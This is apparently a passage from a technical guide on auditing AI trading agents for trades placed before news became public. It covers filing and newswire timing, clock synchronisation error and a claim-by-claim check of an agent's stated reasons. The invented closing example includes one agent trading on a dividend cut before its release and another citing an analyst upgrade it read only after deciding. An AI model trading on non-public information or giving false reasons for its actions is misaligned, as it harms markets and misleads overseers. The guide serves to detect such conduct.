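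Jackson, Jiang and Mitts (2014), in *How Quickly Do Markets Learn?*, started with 42,619 filings by listed companies from June to October 2014 and focused on the 3,394 with at least one trade during the delay before public posting. Prices barely moved in the first 100 seconds or so, and took five to six minutes of trading to reflect half of the filing's total effect. When the public got a filing more than 100 seconds late, about 20 to 30% of the price movement after posting reversed over the next four days. The researchers think ordinary investors overreacted because they didn't know the news was already stale.

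These results describe the longer delays better than the typical one, because the median delay was 151 seconds for filings with a trade in the interval and 22 seconds for those without. In the later paper, Bolandnazar and colleagues found that when early recipients could expect a longer head start, they traded less intensively and waited longer before their first trade.

It's hard to call forty subscribers the investing public, so a filing from those years should count as public from when it was posted on the website, unless the company had already announced the news elsewhere. An agent or program using the feed could then have a negative margin even though its owner had bought the data openly from a government contractor.

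In December 2014 the SEC's chair, Mary Jo White, promised Congress that filings would appear on the SEC's website before they reached subscribers. Ho and Zhang (2018), in *Information Leakage Prior to SEC Form Filings*, date the fix to March 2015.

### Using EDGAR times today

The gap between acceptance and posting is now a small problem during business hours. Ho and Zhang cite a 2009 SEC specification under which accepting and distributing a filing usually takes no more than two minutes. The gap can be much longer outside business hours, because SEC rules have long treated most filings that arrive after 5:30 pm New York time as filed on the next business day, and the public generally can't see them until the next morning. Suppose EDGAR accepts a filing at 6:10 pm on Monday and posts it at 6:00 am on Tuesday. An agent that decides to buy at 7:00 pm on Monday, while after-hours trading is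 still open, does so 50 minutes after the filing was accepted but 11 hours before it was posted.

An operator can collect its own evidence of posting times. Jackson and colleagues did this by monitoring the SEC's public feed of latest filings and recording when each new filing appeared. A filing must have been public by the time the monitor detected it, so the recorded time is the latest it could have been posted.

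News doesn't always come out first on EDGAR, though. Ho and Zhang compared share prices in the half hour before and the half hour after acceptance, across 617,519 filing events from 1994 to 2017. The shares that rose most before acceptance also tended to rise most afterwards, and the pattern continued after the 2015 repair. They interpret this as leakage but stress that they have no direct evidence of illegal trading. Press releases issued before filing could also explain some of the early price movement. A reviewer who finds a trade twenty minutes before a filing should look for an earlier press release before suspecting a leak.

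### Newswires and scheduled statistics

Companies often distribute announcements through a commercial newswire, such as Business Wire. The company uploads the text in advance and sets a release time, so the wire's systems hold inside information until then. In 2015 US authorities charged a group of hackers and traders who had exploited this interval by stealing press releases before they were published. The check should use the release time, not the upload time.

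News agencies usually send clients a one-line alert before they write the full story, and a database may keep only the time of the story. If a reviewer uses that time, an agent that acted on the alert will seem to have placed its order before the news was published. The alert goes to paying clients, but payment alone doesn't make information private. The Second Circuit treated the Dow Jones tape as the medium of widest circulation, although brokers and newsrooms paid for it.

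Government statistics have official release times, such as 8:30 am in New York for the monthly US jobs report. Statistical offices sometimes show figures to officials or journalists beforehand under an embargo, a promise not to publish or use them before the release. The information becomes public when the office publishes it, which may not be at the scheduled time. On 21 August 2024 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics was due to publish a revision to its employment figures at 10:00 am. It posted the revision about half an hour late, and several banks got the numbers before then by telephoning the bureau. A check that used the scheduled time would not flag a trade by one of those banks at 10:10, even though the figures were not yet public.

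Revisions to economic data can hide a trade made on information that wasn't yet public. Suppose a statistics office reports on 4 September that the economy added 120,000 jobs, then cuts the figure to 80,000 on 2 October. On 20 September, an agent sells shares and gives as its reason that only 80,000 jobs were added. A database that overwrites old figures will show 80,000 next to the date of 4 September, so the sale will appear to follow publication, even though the agent used the revised figure twelve days before it came out. Storing economic data by vintage, meaning the figures as they stood on each date, solves this problem. Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Track or Follow?* for the economic data that their experimental trading agents read.

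### Web pages whose dates change

A web page can display a publication time of 9:50 and contain a paragraph that an editor added at 11:15. If an agent cites a fact from that paragraph, the displayed time is 85 minutes too early, and a decision the agent made at 10:30 will wrongly appear to have come after the fact was published. Some sites also show the time of the last update, but this can be too late. If an editor corrects a spelling mistake at 3 pm, news published that morning can appear to date from the afternoon.

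Saved copies of a web page can narrow down when a fact appeared on it. If a public web archive has a copy from 10:40 without the fact and another from 11:30 with it, the fact appeared on the page between those times. The exact text in the agent's read log can also show which version existed when the agent read the page, but not whether the public could see that version.

Feng and colleagues let agents use a news item only if its record had been both created and last updated before the cutoff for that week's decision. This rule discards some items that had only trivial edits after the cutoff, but it also excludes new text added to older records. Letting in such text is the more dangerous error when the purpose is to find early trades.

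### A forecast at a guessable address

Publishers also create pages before they want anyone to read them, as the UK's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) did in November 2025. The OBR, the official forecaster, publishes an assessment of the economy and public finances with each Budget. Its forecast can move government bond prices, so it stays secret until the Chancellor finishes the Budget speech.

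On 26 November the web developer uploaded the forecast to what everyone involved believed was a private draft area of the OBR's website, but anyone who entered the right address could open the file. The address was easy to guess. The BBC (2025) reported that the previous autumn's file name had ended in "Oct_2024" and the new one in "November_2025".

The OBR published its own investigation within a week. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, then checked the timeline against fuller server records. The NCSC's *Early access to OBR Economic and Fiscal Outlook* (2026) sets out both accounts side by side.

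| Time on 26 November 2025 | Event | Who could have known the contents |
|---|---|---|
| 11:30–11:35 | The developer uploads the files | Officials and the developer |
| 11:35:17 | The first full download succeeds | One outside requester |
| 11:41 | Reuters sends an alert about £26.1 billion of tax rises | Reuters' clients, and whoever had made the first 13 downloads |
| About 11:50 | Images and figures spread widely online | Anyone following the Budget |
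| 12:07 | The developer renames the file | Anyone following the Budget |
| 13:38 | The Chancellor finishes speaking | Everyone |

Before the file was uploaded, there had been 534 unsuccessful requests for it, the earliest on the previous afternoon. Of these, 520 appeared to come from the same software, which tried the address every 60 to 90 seconds for hours at a time. The first successful download came from one of the internet addresses that this software had used. The NCSC thinks it highly likely that the requests were automated, and found nothing to suggest a hostile cyber attack. A trading agent with a tool for fetching web pages could easily request a file repeatedly in the same way.

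There are arguments both ways on whether the forecast was public at 11:35. The file had no password, so anybody who tried the address could open it, and a British court might accept that a persistent guesser had shown diligence within the meaning of the 1993 Act. But nobody had announced the file, and only one requester had it. Bondi and Wheatley discuss *United States v. Royer*, a US case in which the judge told the jury that a fact isn't public merely because a person who knows where to look can find it, and that it must also be readily available or widely distributed. They consider this instruction outdated, since a search engine can make a single post on an obscure website readily available. That objection doesn't fit the OBR's file, which people could open by guessing its address rather than finding it through a search engine.

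On balance, 11:41 is the better first public time for the tax figure, because the alert reached a large part of the market at once. For figures in the forecast that weren't in an alert, the time is closer to 11:50. The upload is still worth recording as the earliest defensible time. An agent that decided at 11:38, citing the tax rises, would have a margin of about plus three minutes measured from the first download and minus three minutes measured from the alert. If it had decided at 11:30, the trade would be early whichever time is used.

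The case also shows that a publisher's own records can be far from complete. The OBR's investigators counted 43 successful downloads before the file was renamed, but the NCSC found 20,547 full downloads in the same period, and at least 24,701 downloads altogether. The counts differed because an outside company, Cloudflare, kept copies of the site's files on its own servers and answered most of the requests itself, and the OBR didn't have Cloudflare's logs at first. The OBR also struggled to withdraw the forecast, because renaming the file or clearing the local copies didn't remove Cloudflare's copies around the world.

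The OBR's investigators also found one premature access to the March 2025 forecast, and MNI's *OBR report into early EFO release; March 2025 was also accessed early* quotes them as saying the explanation was most likely benign. The fuller logs showed sixteen premature accesses. Logs more than a year old no longer existed, so the NCSC couldn't rule out early access to older forecasts. For those forecasts, the official publication time is only the latest time at which outsiders could first have read them.

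The NCSC recommended moving future forecasts to GOV.UK, the government's central website. The OBR's *Response to the November 2025 Economic and fiscal outlook publication error* (2026) describes an interim arrangement that uses both GOV.UK and the OBR's own site. A reviewer therefore needs both posting times and should use the earlier one.

### How far news databases lag

Reviewers will often take publication times from a commercial news database, because it covers thousands of companies in a single format. *Track or Follow?* gives a good measure of how late these times can be. Feng and colleagues used items published between July 2024 and September 2026 by Benzinga, a financial newswire, about the 100 most heavily traded companies in the S&P 500. They used the time when the vendor created its record of an item as the publication time.

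Feng and colleagues tested the vendor's timestamps for earnings news against the times at which the SEC's own clock recorded acceptance of the matching company filings. Of 2,709 earnings items, 72% appeared after the SEC had accepted the filing, by a median of 32 minutes. EDGAR posts filings within about two minutes during business hours, so using posting times instead would hardly change the result for filings accepted during those hours. The other 28% appeared before the filing, as expected when companies issue a press release first. Feng and colleagues label this analysis exploratory because they specified it after unlocking the outcome data. It also covers just one vendor and very large companies, so the 32 minutes shouldn't be used as a standard correction.

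A lag of this size would produce plenty of false alarms. Suppose EDGAR posts a company's results at 10:06, and an agent reads the filing directly and decides to buy at 10:12. The news item appears in the database at 10:37, and the agent cites it in its evening report. By the database time the margin is minus 25 minutes, but the results had been public for six minutes when the agent decided. The citation is wrong and the trade isn't early. (Finding the earliest source of a cited fact is a separate job from dating each source.)

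The delay also affects how useful the news is for trading. A language model in the study rated how good or bad each item was for the company. The ratings had a correlation of 0.119 with the share's movement relative to the market over the day of the event and the next day. When the movement was measured from the first trade after the item appeared, the correlation fell to 0.023, so most of the association came from price movements that had already happened. Of the items by named contributors, 19.0% mentioned the price change, compared with 0.6% of those from the newswire's own desk. An agent that cites an item mentioning the price change may have been following the price.

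Databases of analysts' recommendations have similar faults. Researchers and traders have long used one called I/B/E/S, which records when analysts upgrade or downgrade a share. *Are Analysts' Recommendations Informative?* (Bradley, Clarke and colleagues, 2014) compared its timestamps with those of newswires and found that I/B/E/S was systematically late for recommendations issued during trading hours. By the newswire times, shares rose 1.83% in the half hour after an upgrade and fell 2.10% after a downgrade. By the I/B/E/S times, the same recommendations seemed to have almost no effect (−0.07% and −0.09%), because the market had already reacted by the time recorded in the database. If its orders were checked against the I/B/E/S times, an agent that bought promptly on an upgrade would look as if it had known about the upgrade in advance.

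A record's contents can also change after publication. In *Rewriting History*, Ljungqvist, Malloy and Marston (2009) compared seven downloads of the I/B/E/S recommendation history made between 2000 and 2007. Between 1.6% and 21.7% of the matching records differed from one download to the next. Some recommendations had changed, and other records had appeared, disappeared or lost the analyst's name. A reviewer who downloads the history a year after a trade may find no trace of an upgrade that the agent read, so the operator should keep a dated copy of the record as it stood on the day of the trade.

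## How clock error limits the comparison

The margin is the difference between readings from two machines' clocks. The operator's server may record the time of the decision, a broker the time of the order, and a newswire or regulator the time of publication. If the operator's clock is a minute slow, a decision to buy made thirty seconds after an announcement will seem to come thirty seconds before it. Before calling a trade early, a reviewer therefore needs to know how far off each clock could have been.

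### Offset and drift

A clock's offset is the difference between its reading and the true time, which for computers is Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the world standard that national laboratories keep with atomic clocks. Drift is the rate at which the offset changes. An ordinary computer keeps time with a quartz crystal, whose frequency is always slightly off and varies with temperature. A frequency error of ten parts per million is common and produces a drift of 0.86 seconds a day. At that rate, a computer must correct its clock about every 83 minutes to stay within 50 milliseconds of UTC, or every ten seconds to stay within 100 microseconds (millionths of a second).

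The possible error therefore grows from one correction to the next:

possible error = error left after the last correction + drift rate × time since then.

A server's clock could be six seconds off a week after the server loses contact with its time source. The agent keeps trading and nothing else has to fail, so the operator should log each clock correction and its size.

Clock corrections can also put a log's timestamps out of sequence. Software usually corrects a small error by running the clock slightly fast or slow for a while, but corrects a large one by making the clock jump. If the clock jumps back two seconds between a fetch and an order, the order can get an earlier timestamp than the fetch. The entry numbers in an append-only log still give the right sequence.

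### How computers set their clocks

Most computers correct their clocks over the internet with the Network Time Protocol (NTP), which dates from the 1980s. Asking a server for the time isn't enough, because the answer is already old when it arrives. NTP estimates the delay from four timestamps:

1. The computer sends a request and records the time on its own clock, T1.
2. The server receives the request at T2 on the server's clock.
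3. The server sends its reply, which contains T2 and the sending time T3.
4. The computer receives the reply at T4 on its own clock.

The computer then calculates

offset = ((T2 − T1) + (T3 − T4)) / 2

round-trip delay = (T4 − T1) − (T3 − T2).

Suppose the computer's clock is 30 milliseconds slow and a message takes 10 milliseconds each way. If the computer's clock reads 0 when it sends the request, the four timestamps might be 0, 40, 42 and 22 milliseconds. The formula gives the correct offset, (40 + 20) / 2 = 30 milliseconds, and a round trip of 22 − 2 = 20 milliseconds.

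The offset formula assumes that the request and the reply take equally long. If the request had taken 16 milliseconds and the reply 4, the timestamps would have been 0, 46, 48 and 22. The round trip would still be 20 milliseconds, but the estimated offset would be 36, which is 6 milliseconds too high. The computer can't detect this error because it can't measure either journey separately. However, if the server's clock is right, the error can't exceed half the round trip, here 10 milliseconds, and would reach that limit only if one of the journeys took no time.

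NTP usually keeps a computer's clock within tens of milliseconds of UTC over the public internet, and often much closer. On a local network, the error can be less than a millisecond.

Exchanges and fast traders need more accuracy than this, so they use the Precision Time Protocol (PTP). A reference clock, often one that gets its time from satellites, sends a message at t1, and the other computer receives it at t2. That computer sends a message back at t3, which the reference clock receives at t4. The offset of the computer's clock is ((t2 − t1) − (t4 − t3)) / 2, again assuming equal delays in both directions. PTP's greater accuracy comes from the equipment. The network card can stamp each message as it passes, whereas NTP typically relies on ordinary software, which may record the time late if the computer is busy. Suitable switches also measure how long they hold each message so that the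 computer can subtract that delay. A network built this way can keep its clocks within a microsecond of each other.

### What regulators require

The EU's *Commission Delegated Regulation* 2025/1155 of 12 June 2025 replaced its previous standard for business clocks, RTS 25, from 2 March 2026. The UK still uses its own copy of RTS 25. In July 2026 its markets regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, made new record-keeping rules that take effect in April 2028. These rules, in the FCA's *Markets in Financial Instruments* instrument of 2026, keep RTS 25 as the accuracy standard for exchanges' order records.

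In the US, the FINRA standard for clocks that record events in listed shares is 50 milliseconds, according to an SEC order in the Federal Register (2017). Exchanges must keep their clocks within 100 microseconds of the time kept by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, according to WatersTechnology's *Clock Synchronization for CAT Plan Still Lacking, Sources Say*. The SEC has been reviewing the Consolidated Audit Trail since 2025, so a reviewer should confirm which limits applied on the day of the trade.

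| Largest permitted error | Exchanges | Brokers and other exchange members | High-frequency traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 100 microseconds, or 1 millisecond if the trading system takes longer than 1 millisecond to respond | 1 second for trading by voice, privately negotiated trades and quotes that need a human reply | 100 microseconds |
| UK | As in the EU | 1 millisecond, or 1 second for the slower methods listed above | 100 microseconds |
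| US | 100 microseconds | 50 milliseconds, or 1 second for orders handled by hand | No separate limit |

The EU row is incomplete. RTS 25 set a limit of one millisecond for any trading outside the special categories, but the table in the European Commission's *Annexes* to the 2025 regulation has no line for such trading. The table therefore gives no figure for a member whose trading agent takes ten seconds over each decision, because that member is not a high-frequency trader and doesn't trade by voice. The member must still synchronise its clocks to UTC.

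None of these limits applies to an operator who is only a broker's customer. In that case, the rules cover the broker's timestamp for the order but not the operator's timestamp for the decision.

Timestamps can also be recorded in finer units than the permitted clock error. The fastest EU exchanges must record times to a tenth of a microsecond, although their clocks are allowed to be off by up to 100 microseconds. The last three digits help to order events recorded by the same clock, but are of little use for comparing times from different clocks.

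An order's timestamp can be wrong even if the clock is accurate. If the operator's software queues log entries and timestamps them as it writes them to disk, the times may be seconds late. EU rules require exchanges and their members to identify the exact point where their systems apply a timestamp, and to show that this point stays the same. Even so, ESMA (2026), the EU's markets regulator, had to explain whether a rule on sending data to the consolidated tape (a combined public feed of prices) meant the time when an order reaches the exchange's gateway or the time when it enters the order book. ESMA chose the moment when the exchange registers the order in a way that determines its place in the sequence.

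### The interval rule

**Time uncertainty** is the range within which the true time of a recorded event must lie. If the order has the recorded time t_o and an error of at most e_o, its true time lies between t_o − e_o and t_o + e_o. The same goes for a publication time t_p with an error of at most e_p. The order certainly came first only if

t_o + e_o < t_p − e_p,

that is, if the latest possible order time is before the earliest possible publication time. Publication certainly came first if t_p + e_p < t_o − e_o. If neither condition holds, the two ranges overlap or touch, and the clocks can't settle the sequence.

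In the merger example, the software submitted the order at 10:02:00. If its clock was within 50 milliseconds of UTC and the newswire released the story at 10:41:00, give or take a second, then the latest possible order time is 10:02:00.05 and the earliest possible publication time is 10:40:59. The order therefore came first by at least 38 minutes and 58 seconds.

Suppose that a statistics office releases jobs figures at 8:30:00.000, with an error of at most 10 milliseconds, and an agent's order is timestamped 8:29:59.980, with an error of at most 50 milliseconds. The recorded times put the order 20 milliseconds before the release, but the order could have gone out as late as 8:30:00.030, and the figures could have appeared as early as 8:29:59.990. A reviewer should therefore record the sequence as undecided. Calling the order "probably early" based on the recorded times would assume that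 the clocks are more accurate than anyone has shown them to be.

To test the margin itself, the reviewer uses the decision time and its error instead of the order time and its error. If the order certainly came before publication, the decision did too, but a decision may have come before publication even when the order came after.

The rule is reliable only if both error limits are correct. A regulator's tolerance is how accurate a clock should have been, but the clock may not have met it on the day in question. FINRA requires brokers to log each synchronisation and any drift beyond the limit, and to keep these logs for at least five years. Brokers must also certify that their clocks comply, but under FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 17-09* they keep the certificates themselves and produce them if a regulator asks. In a close case, the synchronisation log for that day is much better evidence of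 the clock's accuracy than the certificate.

When one clock stamps both events, its offset cancels out. An operator could run its monitor for new filings on the same machine as the agent. If the monitor recorded a filing at 10:06:12 and the agent started its decision at 10:06:15, the filing was public first, even if the clock was an hour wrong, as long as the clock didn't jump in between. If the agent started its decision before the monitor recorded the filing, the order is uncertain, because the filing may have been public before the monitor detected it.

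### Coarse timestamps, time zones and block times

Many publication times have no seconds. A story marked 10:41 came out from 10:41:00 up to 10:42:00 if the publisher drops the seconds, or from 10:40:30 to 10:41:30 if it rounds to the nearest minute. If the publisher's method is unknown, the range runs from 10:40:30 to 10:42:00. A decision at 10:40:50 then falls inside the range, so we can't tell whether the decision or the story came first. The same rule applies as before, with the ends of the range replacing t_p − e_p and t_p + e_p.

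A date without a time covers 24 hours, so the comparison can't show whether an order placed on that date came before or after publication. The date's time zone also matters. 24 October begins in Tokyo when it is 11:00 am on 23 October in New York, so an agent in New York that bought at noon on the 23rd could legitimately have read a Tokyo announcement dated the 24th before buying.

Time zones cause errors of whole hours. An article on Mondaq (2025) reports that the FCA has raised concerns about wrong trading times when the clocks change, and that Luxembourg's regulator found firms reporting local time instead of UTC. Britain and the US change their clocks on different dates, so New York, usually five hours behind London, was only four hours behind in the last week of October 2026. Suppose a London site published a merger story at 14:41 on 28 October, and an agent in New York decided to buy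 at 10:01 local time. The story came out at 10:41 New York time, so the margin is minus 40 minutes. A reviewer who subtracted the usual five hours would date the story to 9:41, get a margin of plus 20 minutes and pass a trade that the agent decided on before the story came out.

When clocks go back, one local hour happens twice. In New York, 1:30 am on 1 November 2026 was both 5:30 and 6:30 UTC. Share trading is closed at that hour, but crypto trading is open. A time recorded without a time zone may also have several possible values, hours apart. The reviewer should calculate the margin for each possible value, and call the trade early only if it is early for every value that other evidence hasn't ruled out.

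Blockchains usually record a time for each block of transactions, not for each transaction. In Bitcoin, a block's time must be later than the median of the previous eleven blocks' times, and computers on the network reject a block whose time is more than two hours ahead of theirs. Within those limits, the miner who makes the block can choose its time, which can even be earlier than the previous block's. Ethereum has fixed twelve-second slots, and each block's time is the start of its slot.

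A transaction may wait for several blocks if its fee is too low, so even an exact block time doesn't establish when the agent submitted it. On Ethereum, the agent can't have submitted it more than a few seconds after the block time, but could have done so hours before. The operator's own log therefore remains the main source for order times for agents like those in Barton and colleagues' first system, which traded on a blockchain.

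### Putting events in order without comparing clocks

Sometimes a reviewer can establish the sequence without relying on clocks at all. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport showed how in his 1978 paper *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*. He defined a relation called "happened before" with three rules:

- If two events occur in the same process and *a* comes before *b*, then *a* happened before *b*.
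- If *a* is the sending of a message and *b* is its receipt, then *a* happened before *b*.
- If *a* happened before *b*, and *b* happened before *c*, then *a* happened before *c*.

Two events are "concurrent" if these rules don't connect them in either direction. Neither could have influenced the other through the recorded messages, so the messages don't show which came first, though the events may have happened at different times.

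Suppose the agent's software downloads a filing from a regulator's public website, puts the text into the model's input, receives a decision and sends an order. Each step needs the result of the one before it, so the filing was on the public website before the agent ordered, even if the website's clock and the agent's clock disagree by an hour. This conclusion requires a genuine log and a public source. If the filing came from a private feed, the same sequence would prove only that the agent had the text before it ordered.

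To prove that a trade was early, a reviewer would need a chain of messages running the other way, from the order to the publication. Such a chain rarely exists, because a newswire that releases a merger story at 10:41 has received nothing from an agent that bought at 10:02. The order and the publication are then concurrent in Lamport's sense, and only clocks can show which came first. A reviewer can therefore use messages to clear an agent, but nearly always needs timestamps to show that it traded early.

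The FCA's new rules require exchanges to give every event a sequence number, which fixes the order of two events at one exchange however close together they were. There is no shared sequence across exchanges. Markets Media reported that Kara Stein, then an SEC commissioner, objected that with timestamps up to 50 milliseconds out of sync, regulators could work out the order of only 8% of unrelated share trades.

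A reviewer can also use messages to estimate how far apart two clocks were. An order and its acknowledgement make a round trip like an NTP exchange, so a reviewer who has both logs can apply the offset formula months later. Suppose the agent's software sent an order at 10:02:00.000 by the operator's clock. The broker recorded its arrival at 10:01:59.955 and its own reply at 10:01:59.957, and the software received the reply at 10:02:00.032. An order can't arrive before it leaves, so at least one of the clocks is wrong. The offset is (−45 − 75) / 2 = −60 milliseconds and the round trip is 30 milliseconds, so the broker's clock was between 45 and 75 milliseconds behind the operator's. If the broker's synchronisation log shows that its clock was accurate, the reviewer can correct the operator's decision time by subtracting 45 to 75 milliseconds.

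### The Federal Reserve's announcement of 18 September 2013

At 2:00 pm Washington time on 18 September 2013, the US Federal Reserve announced that it would keep buying $85 billion of bonds a month. Most investors had expected it to buy less. Nanex, a market data analysis firm, reported that the prices of futures in Chicago and shares in New York moved together, within about three milliseconds of 2:00. If the news left Washington at exactly 2:00, prices in Chicago moved before it could have arrived there.

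The computers that match Chicago's futures orders are in Aurora, Illinois, about 1,000 km from the Federal Reserve's headquarters. Light in a vacuum travels 299,792 km in a second, so the shortest possible delay is

1,000 / 299,792 = 0.0033 seconds, or 3.3 milliseconds.

Light travels about a third slower in glass fibre than in a vacuum, so a signal would have taken 4.9 milliseconds through a straight cable. Reports at the time put the delay on real routes at about seven milliseconds. New York's share exchanges have their computers in New Jersey, about 300 km from Washington, a distance light covers in one millisecond.

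The interval rule shows how accurate the clocks must be to support the accusation. If Chicago reacted at three milliseconds past the hour and the news needed seven milliseconds to arrive, the combined clock error has to be below four milliseconds. If the news needed only 3.3 milliseconds, the shortest time physically possible, the error has to be below 0.3 milliseconds. Clocks that only met the 50-millisecond standard for brokers would be too inaccurate to settle the question. Comparing the two markets with each other doesn't depend on the Federal Reserve's clock. A signal travelling from Washington at the speed of light would have reached New Jersey 2.3 milliseconds before it reached Aurora. If the two exchanges' clocks agreed more closely than that, a simultaneous reaction would be hard to explain with a single signal from Washington.

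There is a fairly innocent explanation. Reporters had received the statement in advance, under an embargo that ended at 2:00. A news company could have sent the text to a computer near Chicago before then and programmed it to release the news at 2:00. Its customers there would have received the news no earlier than its official release time, but several milliseconds before anyone waiting for a signal from Washington. The speed of light can show that the text left Washington early, but not that anyone traded on it before 2:00.

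Hern (2013), in *400ms of insider information*, describes an earlier case from the same year with a longer gap. Nanex found that trading in natural gas futures and funds surged about 400 milliseconds before the official release of a weekly US government gas report on 31 January. The price of one fund fell about 1% within roughly a tenth of a second. Error in clocks of ordinary accuracy can't explain a gap that large. But the gap doesn't establish that the traders had inside information, because somebody may have published the report slightly early. Hern points out that a newswire that publishes early may break an embargo, but it also makes the information public. In that case the report became public about 400 milliseconds before its official release, and the trades may not have been early.

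### When milliseconds matter

Trading agents built on language models are much slower than the programs in these two cases. A model call usually takes seconds, as in Tian and colleagues' audit, and this delay often shows whether the agent could have used the information when the order time alone can't. The order at 8:29:59.980 came only 20 milliseconds before the jobs figures, so its time didn't settle the question. If the model call behind it started at 8:29:55, and the model couldn't fetch anything during the call, the agent used only information it had five seconds before the release, and a clock error of 60 milliseconds is too small to change that conclusion.

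Clock error is also unlikely to matter for news that arrives without warning. Suppose an agent makes one decision at a random moment in a 6.5-hour US trading day, and a story comes out the same day. If the two clocks together could be wrong by 60 milliseconds, it is unclear which came first only when the decision falls within a 120-millisecond window, a chance of about 1 in 195,000. If the story's timestamp leaves out the seconds, the window is a full minute and the chance is about 1 in 390. If the story has only a date, it is always unclear which came first. Getting the seconds for a publication time therefore helps far more than improving a clock's accuracy from 50 milliseconds to one. A news database that lists a publication time later than the true one can do more damage than missing seconds or clock error.

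Clock error matters more around scheduled releases, because agents' decisions often cluster just after them. An operator may set an agent to fetch the jobs figures at 8:30:00 and start a model call as soon as they arrive. If the operator's clock is 40 milliseconds slow, the log may show the agent reading the figures at 8:29:59.990, 10 milliseconds before they were published. The operator then needs either a clock record accurate enough to explain the difference or a saved response from the statistics office's public website, which would show that the figures were already out when the agent read them.

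## Matching a stated reason to its source and comparing the times

An agent's stated reason typically mixes news, figures, price movements and opinion in two or three sentences, and may cite one article, several or none. Before computing a margin, the reviewer therefore has to break the reason into separate facts and trace each one to its earliest public source.

### The procedure

1. Take the stated reason from the log, using the version saved before the order if there is one, and split it into separate factual claims.
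2. Set aside the claims that nobody could date, such as "positive momentum".
3. For each remaining claim, identify the underlying event and the specific fact claimed about it.
4. Find the earliest public source that contains this fact, whether or not the agent cited it. Record its time and the possible error.
5. Find the earliest time at which the fact entered the agent's input, again from any source.
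6. Compute the margin and its range.
7. Test the full order: first public time ≤ read time ≤ decision time ≤ order time.
8. Give each claim one of the five outcomes defined below.

Suppose an agent writes that it bought a company's shares because "it has agreed to a takeover at $52 a share, revenue rose 14% and momentum is positive". This reason contains four claims. The takeover and its price are part of the same event, but each needs its own publication date because the press may have reported the deal before anyone published the price.

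Software can do some of the splitting. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) describes a method for historical tests, in which a model must not use anything from after a chosen date. An extractor divides the model's rationale into claims that each make one verifiable assertion and can be understood alone, and assigns each claim a category. Some categories are enough to determine whether a claim leaks later information. For claims in the other categories, the software searches for evidence. When measuring leakage, the method weights each claim by its estimated influence on the prediction.

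A timing review should record a separate outcome for each claim, because an average would hide one leaked fact among four harmless ones.

### Which claims have a date

A claim has a date if someone published the fact at a particular time. Results, contracts, upgrades and official statistics have dates. So do price movements, because exchange records show when a share had risen 3%. The agent's own forecasts and opinions, such as "demand should recover", don't have dates, and neither do claims that something is absent, such as "no bad news".

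A reviewer can date a reason such as "positive momentum" if the log shows what the agent meant by it. For example, if the log contains a tool output showing that the five-day average price had moved above the twenty-day average, the reviewer can date the last price in that calculation. Without such a record, the phrase could describe almost any share that has gone up recently.

### Finding the event and its earliest source

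Many articles repeat the same event, so it helps to group them first. To count a widely copied story only once, Feng and colleagues' trading system grouped news items that had the same event type and whose headlines overlapped by at least 30% on a standard measure. It then used a model to check whether each group repeated an event from the previous eight weeks. A reviewer could use the same groups to find candidate sources, but would still have to read the articles, because two stories about a merger can fall into one group when only the later one gives the price.

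The next step is to look for an official document behind the articles. US companies report important events on a form called an 8-K. Feng and colleagues compared a model's labels for news items with the types of 8-K the company filed from two days before each item to one day after. Given one item with a matching earnings filing and one without, the model gave the higher earnings score to the right item about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 61% for deals such as mergers and 56% for management changes. They attribute these lower figures to the broad legal categories on the form. Automatic matching looks useful for earnings but much too weak for mergers, which matter most in insider dealing cases.

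The article an agent cites is often not the earliest source. In that study, 72% of the earnings items appeared after the company's filing, with a median delay of 32 minutes. A reviewer should search the regulator's filings, the company's newswire and website, news agency alerts and archived web pages, and record where they looked. An earlier source can clear the agent, but one may exist even if the reviewer doesn't find it, so every finding of an early trade depends on how thorough the search was.

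### The margin and the full order

The margin could be off in either direction by up to the sum of the errors in the decision time and the first public time. Under the interval rule, the trade counts as early only if the highest possible margin is below zero.

A stated reason passes only if the margin is positive and the reviewer confirms that the agent read the fact before deciding, since the fact may have been public for hours without the agent seeing it. An order that seems to precede its own decision suggests a faulty clock or the wrong decision record, and the reviewer has to fix that before judging the reason.

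| Outcome | What the reviewer found |
|---|---|
| Consistent | The fact became public, and the agent then read it, decided and ordered, in that sequence |
| Early trade | The highest possible margin is below zero |
| Cited but never read | The fact was public in time, but a complete read log has no trace of it before the decision |
| Undatable | The claim contains nothing with a publication time |
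| Undetermined | The possible times overlap, or a record that the comparison needs is missing |

A trade with a negative margin is early regardless of what the read log contains, though the log may later help explain the trade.

A language model can mention a company's 2019 bankruptcy without having read about it that day, because it may know the fact from training. The outcome "cited but never read" therefore refutes a stated reason only if the fact is too recent for the model to have learned in training.

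None of the five outcomes fits well when an agent reads news before publication but trades after it. Suppose an agent reads a leaked draft at 9:50, the company publishes the news at 10:41, and the agent decides to trade at 10:45. The trade isn't early and the stated reason may be true, but the agent had inside information for 51 minutes. The reviewer should report the early reading separately.

### An invented example with four trades

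The companies and times below are invented. All times are New York time on the same day. Times given with seconds are accurate to within one second, so the difference between two of them can be off by at most two seconds. The log is complete.

| Trade and stated reason | First public time | Read time | Decision time | Order time | Margin | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys Dunmore Rail, citing a new contract | 13:47:10 | 13:52:28 | 13:52:30 | 13:52:41 | +5 min 20 s | Consistent |
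| Sells Corvane Gas, citing a dividend cut to 12 cents | 11:05:00 | 10:48:07 | 10:48:10 | 10:48:25 | −16 min 50 s | Early trade |
| Buys Pellworth Bank, citing an analyst's upgrade | 8:15:00 | 16:10:20 | 12:30:00 | 12:30:15 | +4 h 15 min | Cited but never read |
| Buys Istra Foods, citing "positive momentum" and plans for a second factory | 15:03, seconds unknown | 15:03:18 | 15:03:20 | 15:03:31 | −41 s to +51 s | Undatable (momentum), undetermined (factory) |

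The agent's report on Dunmore Rail cites the wrong document for a fact the agent had properly read. It cites a newspaper article published at 14:20:00, which gives a margin of minus 27 minutes and 30 seconds. But the company had disclosed the contract in a regulatory filing at 13:47:10, and the log contains the text of that filing in the agent's input two seconds before the decision.

For Corvane Gas, the reviewer finds no mention of the 12-cent dividend in any filing, press release or archived page before 11:05:00, but the figure was in the agent's input almost 17 minutes earlier.

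The Pellworth Bank trade would pass a check that only compared the decision time with the publication time, because the upgrade had been public all morning. But the agent decided on the purchase at 12:30 and first read about the upgrade at 16:10:20, while collecting material for its evening report, so the upgrade can't be the reason for the purchase.

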